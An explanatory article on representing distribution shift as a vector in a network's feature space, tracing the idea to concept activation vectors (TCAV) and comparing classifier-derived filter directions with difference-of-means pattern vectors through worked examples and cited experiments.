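# Distribution shift as a direction in a network's feature space, and its origin in concept activation vectors

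## What are feature space, prototypes and distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. A model that did well in testing can start to make mistakes when the weather on the road changes, or when its images come from a different hospital's scanner.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier built on CLIP, a widely used network that turns pictures into vectors. The classifier correctly labels a clean photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. Adding salt-and-pepper noise changes its output to "American egret", although its weights are unchanged and a person can still see the bird clearly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the three classifiers studied in the paper fall from 70–76% accuracy on clean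 images to 5–9% under the strongest Gaussian noise, a random grain.

The network represents each image as a list of numbers, called its features. When the images change, their features change. The average change in features over many images is a single vector, with a length and a direction.

This average movement can account for much of the change in the features. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, compared the features of 50,000 ImageNet photographs with those of heavily noised copies. They used cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The average similarity between a photograph and its noisy copy was −0.44. It rose to 0.51 after they subtracted a single vector, the average movement, from all the noisy features. *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) represents distribution shift by such a vector. It takes the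 idea from interpretability research, where a concept activation vector is a direction that represents a human concept such as stripes.

### Features as vectors

A neural network computes in layers and can be split at a chosen layer into two functions. The feature extractor g takes an input x and returns that layer's activations, the numbers its units output. The rest of the network, h, takes those activations and returns a score for each class, so the whole network is h(g(x)). Feature space is the vector space of these activations. It has one dimension per unit, which gives 512 dimensions in the CLIP model of Zhang and colleagues and 768 in the main network of Murphy and colleagues. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed treating this high-dimensional internal state "as an aid, not an obstacle".

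The network can be cut at different layers. If the cut comes just before the last layer, h is usually a linear classifier, and the effect of moving a feature vector is easy to calculate. An earlier cut leaves many nonlinear layers inside h, which makes the effect harder to calculate. Some layers hold more than one vector per image. A vision transformer, for instance, divides the image into patches and keeps a vector for each. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, average the patch vectors at every layer and find that the path of these averages through the network departs further from the clean path as corruption grows. The averaging matters because the patch-level movements of different images share no common direction in multimodal language models, according to *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026).

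As a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose three clean cockatoo photographs have the features (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3). Averaging each coordinate gives their mean, (4, 2).

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. A linear classifier keeps one weight vector for each class, and the class's score is the dot product of that vector with the features, as *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes. (Many classifiers also add a constant per class, which is zero here.) If the weights are (2, 1) for cockatoo and (1, 2) for egret, the features (4, 2) score 10 as a cockatoo and 8 as an egret, so the classifier correctly chooses cockatoo.

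Adding noise to the three photographs moves their features to (1, 4), (5, 3) and (3, 5). Only the second still gets the label "cockatoo". The mean is now (3, 4), which scores 10 as a cockatoo and 11 as an egret. The features moved by (−1, 2) on average, although no photograph's features moved by that amount.

*Beyond Domain Alignment* (2026) gives a shortcut for calculating the change in any linear classifier's scores. When a feature vector moves, the gap between two class scores changes by the dot product of the movement with the difference between the two weight vectors. Here the movement is (−1, 2) and the difference is (1, −1), so the dot product is −3 and the cockatoo's lead of 2 becomes a deficit of 1.

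Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. Between the clean mean (4, 2) and the noisy mean (3, 4), it is 20 / (4.47 × 5), or about 0.89. The label changed despite this high similarity.

The mean gives the position of a cloud of features but not its shape. The covariance matrix describes the shape by recording how widely each coordinate varies and whether each pair of coordinates tends to rise together. In the clean example the two coordinates do tend to rise together, and their covariance, which is the average product of each photograph's two deviations from the mean, is +2/3. For the noisy photographs it is −2/3. The noise therefore turned the cloud as well as moving it, but the vector (−1, 2) records only the move. Shape also changes in real networks. Bao, Deng and He found in *Mint* (2025) that CLIP's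 features draw closer together as corruption gets worse, both within a class and between classes.

### Domains and their prototypes

The source domain is the distribution of data a model was trained on, and the target domain is the different distribution it now receives. Both are joint distributions over inputs and labels. The inputs may be raw pixels or the features a network computes from them, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) applies the same theory to both cases.

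Most experiments on this subject use artificial target domains, because an experimenter can then compare each altered image with its original. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the usual ones in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, at five severities each, to the ImageNet validation images. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 target domains for one source. The corruptions imitate real faults, such as Gaussian noise in low light, motion blur when a camera moves quickly, and frost when ice forms on a lens. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller counterpart with ten classes of tiny images.

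Networks can lose much of their accuracy on these sets. *RobustBench* (2020) lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, which is an error rate of 5.22%. For a WideResNet-28 without adaptation, *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports an average error rate of 43.5% over the 15 corruptions at full severity, and 72.3% on Gaussian noise.

A prototype is the mean feature vector of a set of examples. For a class c with n source examples x₁, …, xₙ, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Subspace*, write it as

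P_c = (g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)) / n

In the invented example, (4, 2) is the source prototype of the class "cockatoo" and (3, 4) is its target prototype. The mean represents a class reasonably well because training tends to gather the features of one class into a compact cluster. It also takes little storage. Lai and colleagues compute the class prototypes once, before deployment, and need no source images afterwards.

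A domain also has a prototype, which is the mean over all its examples regardless of class. Computing the target domain's prototype takes only a batch of unlabeled images, but computing a class prototype there requires knowing which images belong to the class. Those labels aren't available after deployment, so methods use the model's own predictions instead, some of which are wrong.

### Three ways for the data to change

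A joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored as p(x) times p(y|x) or as p(y) times p(x|y), where the bar means "given". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Noise in photographs is also a covariate shift, since a grainy photograph of a cockatoo should still be labelled as a cockatoo. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that shifts in the inputs are the most studied kind in research on test-time adaptation, which means updating a trained model on unlabelled data while it is in use.

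In label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but each class looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, when more of the people who cough have the disease but the disease causes the same symptoms.

Label shift can look like a change in the features. If the source prototypes are (2, 4) for egrets and (4, 2) for cockatoos, a domain with equal numbers of both birds has its prototype at (3, 3). If cockatoos then make up 90% of the photographs, the domain's prototype moves to (3.8, 2.2), even though no individual photograph has changed.

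Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between input and label. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When the pattern of traffic changes, the same counts can lead to a quite different situation a few minutes later. If only this relation changes and the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of features also stays the same, so the average movement is zero even if the model performs badly.

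Terminology for distribution shift is not standardized. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for when classes appear that were absent in training. The "concept" in concept shift is unrelated to the one in concept activation vectors, where it means something a person could name, such as stripes.

Real shifts are often mixtures of these types. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but that critics have found them insufficient for common tasks. The type of shift also depends on whether it is described in pixels or in features. Noise is a covariate shift in pixels, but it moves the cockatoos to (3, 4) in feature space, close to where the clean egrets were. A feature vector there used to indicate an egret and now may well come from a cockatoo, so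 the relation between features and labels has changed. *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations* (Vega and Greiner, 2022) studies a situation of this kind, in which the inputs and their relation to labels both differ between domains, but a suitable linear map and translation of each domain would bring them back into agreement. The simplest case is a pure translation, which a single vector describes completely.

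### Why summarise a shift as a direction

A full description of how a cloud of points in 768 dimensions has changed is unwieldy, but the average movement is a single vector of 768 numbers. This vector is in the same space as the features, so it can be added to or subtracted from them.

*Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) measures distribution shift in photographs of the retina. It feeds clean and corrupted versions to a vision-language model and, for each type of corruption, computes the distance between the mean vectors of the clean and corrupted images. The purpose is to relate that distance to changes in the model's output.

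Murphy and colleagues found that the mean feature vectors of related corruptions, such as the various noises or the various blurs, point in similar directions. For accuracy, the shift's direction relative to the classifier's weight vectors matters more. The noisy features in their network pointed partly away from the clean ones, with an average cosine of −0.44, but the network still labelled 57% of photographs with Gaussian noise correctly. In the CLIP model of Zhang and colleagues, the average cosine stayed at 0.59 or above for every corruption, but accuracy under the worst noise was below 10%. This contrast is limited evidence because the networks and noise levels differ, but it fits the rule about score gaps. Features can move far at right angles to the differences between weight vectors without changing any decisions, while a short movement along those differences can change many.

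Finally, one can use the vector to counter the shift. The direct way is to subtract it from the features before they reach h. Murphy and colleagues do roughly this. They have no source data at deployment, so they subtract the mean of the corrupted features, because in theory clean features should average to about zero. Over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.2%, but the gain was very uneven. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2% on images with altered contrast, but only from 57.0% to 57.7% on images with Gaussian noise. *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* instead updates the network's weights during use. One term in its training objective makes the output less sensitive to movement along the vector, and another discourages the features of each class from shifting towards other classes.

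## How does TCAV turn a concept into a direction and test a model with it?

Kim and colleagues developed concept activation vectors to answer questions such as whether stripes matter when a network labels a photograph "zebra". A common explanation at the time was a saliency map, which shades each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would alter a class score. A saliency map covers only one photograph and doesn't identify concepts such as stripes. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) gives one number for a concept across a whole class. It requires no retraining, so users can choose a concept after the network has been trained.

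Earlier work had suggested that a direction could carry meaning. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) showed that adding and subtracting word vectors can give meaningful results. For example, the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word, so the vector from a country to its capital is roughly the same in both cases.

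Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer of a network. These "probes" measure the features without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, probes mislabelled 99% of validation images when trained on the raw pixels and 31% when trained on the features of the last block of layers. The same technique works for labels the network never learned, including human concepts.

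Kim and colleagues credit both lines of work. They added a measure of how the network's output changes with movement along the learned direction.

### From example images to a direction

The user starts with a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the training data. A few dozen images can be enough. For one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

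The network turns both sets into features at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped features from the random ones. Its boundary is a straight line if there are two features and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line, if there are more. The CAV is the vector at right angles to this boundary, known as its normal, pointing to the side with the concept. Kim and colleagues scale it to length 1. (Other ways to compute the direction exist, including subtracting one set's mean from the other's.)

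Suppose there are two features, a₁ and a₂, with two striped photographs at (4, 8) and (8, 5) and two random ones at (1, 4) and (5, 1). The line 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 31.5 runs midway between the two pairs. Its normal is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV is v = (0.6, 0.8).

### From a direction to a score

The next step is to find out what happens to a class score when the features move slightly along v. With g(x) again standing for an image's features, and h_k for the part of the network that scores class k, the sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

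S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h_k(g(x) + εv) − h_k(g(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h_k gives the rate at which the class score changes with each feature. Its dot product with v, S(x), is the rate of change along the concept direction. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the score.

The TCAV score summarises this over a class:

TCAV score = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

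To continue the example, suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra score as 2a₂ − 3 max(0, a₁ − 6). The second term has no effect until a₁ exceeds 6, so the gradient is (0, 2) below that point and (−3, 2) above it. Four zebra photographs give these results:

| Photograph | Features | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 7) | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| B | (4, 6) | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| C | (5, 8) | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
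| D | (8, 7) | (−3, 2) | −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A small step confirms the sensitivity of 1.6 for C. Moving C's features by 0.1v takes them to (5.06, 8.08) and raises the zebra score from 16 to 16.16, an increase of 1.6 times the step length.

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.75 if D's sensitivity were −20. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that it also treats zero sensitivity the same as negative sensitivity, so a score of 0 can mean either that the concept counts against the class or that it has no effect. Kim and colleagues chose signs because they make the result easy to read, and noted that a different measure could take the sizes into account.

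The choice of layer also affects the score. If everything after the layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single CAV can only score exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues therefore leave such layers out of their tests in *Explaining Explainability* (2024). In the example, removing the max term would give all four photographs the gradient (0, 2) and raise the score to 1.

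### What the significance test rules out

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both are random, and the resulting score can make a meaningless direction seem to matter. In the example, A, B and C have the same gradient, so their sensitivities always have the same sign. Every direction with a positive second coordinate scores at least 0.75, and every other direction scores at most 0.25, so even a random direction can't score 0.5.

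Over many meaningless directions, however, the scores should average about 0.5. Keeping the same concept images, Kim and colleagues draw a new batch of random images, train a new classifier and calculate a new score, typically 500 times. They then use a t-test to compare the average score with 0.5, accounting for how much the scores vary between runs. The test is two-sided because a concept can lower a class score as well as raise it. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses, as in their paper, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

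The test filtered out a false result in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the CAVs in that layer failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

Nicolson and colleagues use a variant that does not assume an average score of exactly 0.5. They train some CAVs on one random set against another, and compare the concept's scores with those of these random CAVs. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, makes the same kind of comparison on GoogLeNet with 50 zebra photographs and 120 images per concept. "Striped" scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in three layers against each of two random sets. The tutorial found no significant difference between random concepts.

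Repetition is necessary because single runs can disagree. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, say a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next is realistic. But a concept can pass the test and still have little effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors above 0.5, so the difference is highly significant but tiny. The test also reuses the same concept images in every run. If all the striped photographs happen to show animals, the CAV may partly represent animals, and repeating the test with 500 new batches of random images will not reveal the problem.

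### Comparing two named sets

Kim and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate one concept from another, such as brown hair from black hair, rather than from random images. They called the result a relative CAV. Ordinary CAVs for related concepts often point in similar directions, whereas a relative CAV represents the difference between the concepts. Projecting an image's features onto it shows which concept the image is closer to. With three or more concepts, the negative set combines all the others. For example, a relative CAV for stripes can be trained on striped textures against dotted and meshed ones.

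Comparing source against target has the same form, with the target images in place of the first concept and the source images in place of the second. In the cockatoo example from the previous section, the clean photographs are the source and the noisy ones are the target, so the vector points from clean to noisy. S(x) is the rate at which a class score changes as features move towards the target domain. Nobody has to name what changed, because the two sets of images define the direction.

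The cockatoo example also shows why testing one class is not enough. Along the cockatoos' average movement, (−1, 2), the sensitivity is 0 for the cockatoo score and 3 for the egret score, so testing only the cockatoo score would miss the cause of the wrong label.

Testing a domain shift also differs from ordinary concept testing because the shift has a definite length, while the derivative describes an infinitesimal step. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe TCAV as replacing the later part of the network with a linear approximation around each image's features. This approximation can fail over longer distances. In the zebra example, the striped and random pairs are 5 units apart. If photograph C moved 5 units along v, its sensitivity of 1.6 would predict a rise of 8 in the zebra score. The score would actually rise by only 2, because the second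 term begins to affect it once a₁ passes 6.

The meaning of the vector depends on both sets. Adding artificial noise to a photograph changes nothing else in it, so the vector mostly reflects the noise. Two hospitals may differ in their scanners, patients and disease rates, and the vector can reflect all of these differences.

The choice of negative set affected the CAVs that Nicolson and colleagues trained on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as the negative set, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%. However, CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, now often resembled each other more than they resembled the CAV of any other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspected the shared negative set was the cause, and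 concluded that neither version gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

### The experiments of 2018

Kim and colleagues gave the first evidence that the method works. They began with two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and mostly used relative CAVs. Several results matched common sense: red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others pointed to bias in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which agreed with an earlier study. For "dumbbell", the most important concept was "arms", perhaps because many training photographs show someone holding the weight.

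These findings are plausible, but nobody knew independently what the two networks relied on. Mucsányi and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by whether it matches human expectations, since the model may be using something else. They also note the less obvious result that green scored highly for fire engines, as well as red, and take this as a sign of which countries' fire engines are in the dataset.

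For a stricter check, Kim and colleagues built a task where they could estimate the right answer. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each image. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different amounts of caption noise. Without noise, the caption always named the right class. At 30% noise, a random word replaced the correct caption in 30% of the images. A network could therefore learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

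They tested each network on images without captions to find out whether it had learned to rely on the picture or the caption. High accuracy on these images meant that the network relied on the picture. All four networks relied on the picture for cabs, and their TCAV scores for the picture concept were high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture concept increased with the noise level.

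This experiment is the best evidence in the paper because the comparison does not depend on anyone's intuition. But it is small, with four networks and detailed results for two classes. The reference is also approximate, because removing the captions is itself a distribution shift, so a network could lose accuracy for reasons other than reliance on the words.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the networks with 0% and 100% caption noise. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model on 10-point scales.

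Participants identified the more important concept from the saliency maps only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a serious problem for saliency maps, but the participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study does not show whether people would have understood those better.

Finally, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). They discussed the results with a medical expert. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level and low for an unrelated sign.

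For level 1, one kind of aneurysm scored relatively high, although it is typical of a higher level. This is consistent with the network often grading level 1 cases as level 2. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give this kind of aneurysm less weight at level 1. A TCAV score can thus suggest a cause for an error, but Kim and colleagues did not alter the network to see whether this error would go away, so the cause remains a hypothesis.

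In an appendix, they tried TCAV on inputs designed to fool a network. One was an image of near-random noise that the network classified as a zebra with 100% confidence. Its TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras. They suggested that such a difference could be used to detect attacks, but thought it might not be enough to defend against them.

### Whether a concept is encoded and whether it is used

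Schnoor and colleagues distinguish two easily confused measurements in TCAV. The accuracy of the classifier that produces the CAV shows whether a layer encodes the concept, meaning that a linear classifier can detect it from the layer's features. The sensitivity is meant to show whether the network uses the concept for its prediction.

Kim and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy at each layer on held-out images. Colours were easy to detect throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to detect in higher layers. This shows which layers contain information about a concept, but not whether that information affects the output.

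A layer can encode a concept that has no effect on the model's output. In the zebra example, the classifier tells striped from random photographs perfectly. Suppose the zebra score were 4a₁ − 3a₂. Its gradient would be (4, −3), and the dot product with the stripe direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 0. The layer would still encode stripes perfectly, but moving the activations in the stripe direction would not change the zebra score. Similarly, a classifier may be able to tell noisy photographs from clean ones almost perfectly from a layer's activations, even if the noise has no effect on the labels.

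Trained networks often contain information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used artificial language tasks to show that probes can recover a property with high accuracy even when the task does not require it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that some of this unused information may be left over from earlier processing.

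*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision transformers that count objects, the vectors from which probes can read the count are not always the ones that affect the answer. The experiment used patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another input to see whether the output changes. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object vectors, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object vectors changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count there, so low probe accuracy doesn't prove that a part of the network is irrelevant.

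A gradient better indicates whether a model uses a concept than a probe does, and the two can disagree. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a language model that judges whether statements are true. The paper split the model's activations into many simpler features and ranked them by how closely they matched a probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the gap between the model's "true" and "false" scores responded to them. Many features that were important to the probe had little influence on the model's answer, though a smaller group mattered to both.

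*Best of both worlds* (2021) notes that a high directional derivative shows only that the gradient points in a similar direction to the CAV. It does not measure how much that direction contributed to a particular decision.

A CAV may also encode concepts other than the one it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured shapes in which triangles could have any colour but every red shape was a triangle. The concept "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. The CAV for "red" was similar to the one for "triangle", and the score reflected the network's sensitivity to triangles.

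## Should the direction come from a classifier or from a difference of means?

Kim and colleagues took each CAV from a classifier trained only to tell two sets of images apart. The direction that best separates the sets need not be the direction in which they differ on average. In the stripes example of the previous section, the two directions are the same. The striped photographs average (6, 6.5) and the random ones (3, 2.5), so subtracting the means gives (3, 4), which is also the normal of the classifier's boundary. They match because the photographs within each set differ from one another only at right angles to (3, 4), which is rarely the case with real features.

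The choice matters because a TCAV score depends on the sign of a dot product, and rotating the vector can flip that sign. It matters even more when the vector is meant to represent the direction in which the features moved.

### Two regressions

A linear regression can predict an image's label t from its features a, or a from t. The label is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

Predicting the label from the features means fitting

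t ≈ w · a + b

so that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. The weights w are the filter vector. They work together to predict one number, so each weight depends on what the other features contribute. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, minimise other kinds of error, but their weights are filter vectors too.

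Predicting the features from the label means fitting

a ≈ t h + c

where h is the pattern vector. Least squares gives

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

This is a separate small regression for every feature, so no feature influences another's entry.

The distinction comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a linear classifier's weights mix the signal of interest with a "distractor" component, which can come from noise or unrelated activity. A measurement can therefore get a large weight even if it doesn't respond to the condition under study. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied this argument to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space* and proposed replacing the usual filter with the pattern vector.

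Some concepts, such as the size of a cell nucleus, are a matter of degree. For these, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a regression. Their network sorted patches of breast tissue into tumour and non-tumour. They measured the area, shape and texture of the nuclei in 300 other patches, then used least squares to predict each measure from the network's features. A regression concept vector is therefore a filter vector.

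The rest of the procedure follows TCAV. Texture contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 for the tumour class, while correlation, another texture measure, scored 0.1 and so counted against that class. Graziani and colleagues also proposed a score that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. It multiplies the share of the measure's variation that the regression explains by the ratio of the sensitivities' mean to their standard deviation. One shape measure had a very unstable regression and scored almost zero, which is appropriate because its direction may be random.

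The pattern formula also works for a continuous measure. It gives the average change in the features per unit of the measure, such as per square micrometre of nuclear area. Graziani and colleagues did not compute this version, so their experiment doesn't show how much its result would differ from theirs.

### Why the pattern vector is a difference of means

Suppose a fraction p of the images have label 1 and mean features m₁, and the rest have label 0 and mean features m₀. The labels have mean p and variance p(1 − p). The mean of all the features is p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀.

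A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means. Only images with the label 1 contribute to the mean of a times t, which is p m₁. So

cov(a, t) = p m₁ − p [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Dividing by the variance leaves

h = m₁ − m₀

The group sizes affect the covariance and the variance only through the factor p(1 − p), which cancels in their ratio. We can check this by adding a third random photograph at (3, 2.5) to the stripes example, so that the groups have two and three members. The covariance is then (0.72, 0.96) and the variance is 0.24, so their ratio is still (3, 4).

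How the labels are coded affects the length of h. If "without" is labeled −1 and "with" is labeled +1, the labels are two units apart, so h is half the difference of the means. Halving the vector doesn't change a TCAV score, because it changes no signs, but the length matters if the vector is meant to record how far the features moved.

### What a filter vector does differently

The least-squares filter satisfies the equation Σ w = cov(a, t), where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the features together. This matrix has two parts. One is the within-group covariance S, which describes how images vary around their own group's mean, averaged over both groups. The other comes from the gap between the means, d = m₁ − m₀:

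Σ = S + p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Putting this and the covariance from above into the equation gives

S w + p(1 − p)(d · w) d = p(1 − p) d

S w = p(1 − p)(1 − d · w) d

The number d · w is the gap between the average predictions for the two groups. It lies between 0 and 1, so everything in front of the last d is a positive number, which affects only the length of w. If S has an inverse, the filter therefore points along

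S⁻¹ d

This is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it reduces to the difference of means when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Now suppose the means differ by d = (2, 0) and the within-group covariance is

S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Each feature has variance 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. The inverse of S is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so S⁻¹ d is (5.56, −4.44). This vector points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the difference of means.

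The filter does separate the groups better. Along (1, 0), the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1. Along (1, −0.8), the means are still 2 apart, because the second feature has the same mean in both groups, but the variance within each group is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.36. The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, so the gap between the means grows from 2 to 3.3 standard deviations. If both groups are normally distributed and equally large, a boundary halfway between the means misclassifies about 16% of images along (1, 0) and 5% along (1, −0.8).

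If the first feature responds to both stripes and brightness and the second to brightness alone, a high value of the first could mean stripes or just a bright photograph. The weight of −0.8 on the second feature removes this ambiguity by subtracting most of that feature. Striped photographs have the same average brightness as the others, so the negative weight does not mean that they are darker.

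TCAV makes this mistake when it uses the filter as a direction of movement. If a class score depends only on the second feature, its gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity is then 0 along the difference of means, (1, 0), which is correct, but negative along the filter, (1, −0.8), so stripes would seem to lower the score. If the gradient is (1, 2) instead, the score rises along the difference of means but falls along the filter.

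S often has no inverse, because there are far more features than images. Ridge regression avoids this problem by penalising large weights, which amounts to adding a constant to the diagonal of S. Adding 1 in the example changes the filter to (1, −0.4), about 22 degrees from the difference of means, and a larger constant brings it closer. So the filter's direction, unlike the pattern vector's, depends on a constant that the user chooses.

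### Tests against known directions

Pahde and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated points with two features, where the concept adds 1 to the first feature and doesn't change the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). They then added noise along a slanted line, which correlates the two features as in the example above. The pattern vector still matched the true direction on average, but the filter tilted away from it to cancel the noise. In a version with 1,024 features and 100 more distractors, the pattern vector again stayed close to the true direction, but the SVM's vector did not.

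Changes of scale also distort filters. If one feature's values grow a thousandfold, logistic regression makes the same predictions by dividing that feature's weight by a thousand. The feature's weight in the filter is then close to zero, even though the concept changes the feature a thousand times as much as before. In a pattern vector, the feature's entry grows by the same factor as the feature. Rescaling all the features beforehand reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues say that users of CAVs commonly skip this step.

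The experiments on real networks needed concepts whose direction could be measured. In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, a timestamp was added to 1% of the melanoma images. In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five age groups, 20% of the images in one group were brightened. The third dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of artificial birds in ten classes. Each class has one defining part, such as a particular beak or wing, and all the other parts are chosen at random.

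Pahde and colleagues could then produce the same image with and without the concept and subtract one set of features from the other. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between this difference and each CAV. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, and on all three datasets, the pattern vector matched the measured differences significantly better than the SVM's filter did. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. When they gave some images the wrong concept label, the filters quickly got worse, while the pattern vector hardly changed.

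The alignment test somewhat favours the pattern vector, because it compares directions against a difference of features, and the average of many such differences is a difference of means. But the difference of means is exactly the quantity needed to describe how the features moved.

The FunnyBirds networks also provide a test of TCAV itself. Only one part of each bird predicts its class, so an accurate network has to use that part, and the TCAV score for it should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues reported the score's distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. In VGG16 and the more recent EfficientNet-B0, the distance for the pattern vector averaged 0.5 over the ten classes, and the averages for the filters were lower. In ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum.

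Most of the filters classified more than 90% of unseen images correctly, so low accuracy does not explain their failure. A convolutional layer keeps separate features for each region of the image, and the sensitivity adds up the contributions of all regions. With a filter, VGG16 had noisy negative contributions from all over the image, and for some birds these outweighed the positive contributions from the wing. ResNet-18 was less vulnerable to this noise because its response to the concept was spread across the whole image.

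The significance test in the previous section would not have exposed this. Over 500 repetitions, nearly all the filters' scores differed significantly from 0.5, although some greatly understated how much the network relied on the part. Distance from 0.5 is also a lenient measure, because it treats scores of 0 and 1 equally even when the part defines a class and the correct score is 1.

### Correcting models with each vector

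If a vector represents an unwanted artefact, one can train the network further while penalising its sensitivity to changes along that vector. Pahde and colleagues did this with the pattern vector and with filters from lasso, ridge and logistic regression and an SVM. They then added the artefact to every test image and measured accuracy, which would be low if the network still relied on the artefact.

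| Network | Planted artefact | Uncorrected | Best of the four filters | Pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | Timestamp | 51% | 69% | 71% |
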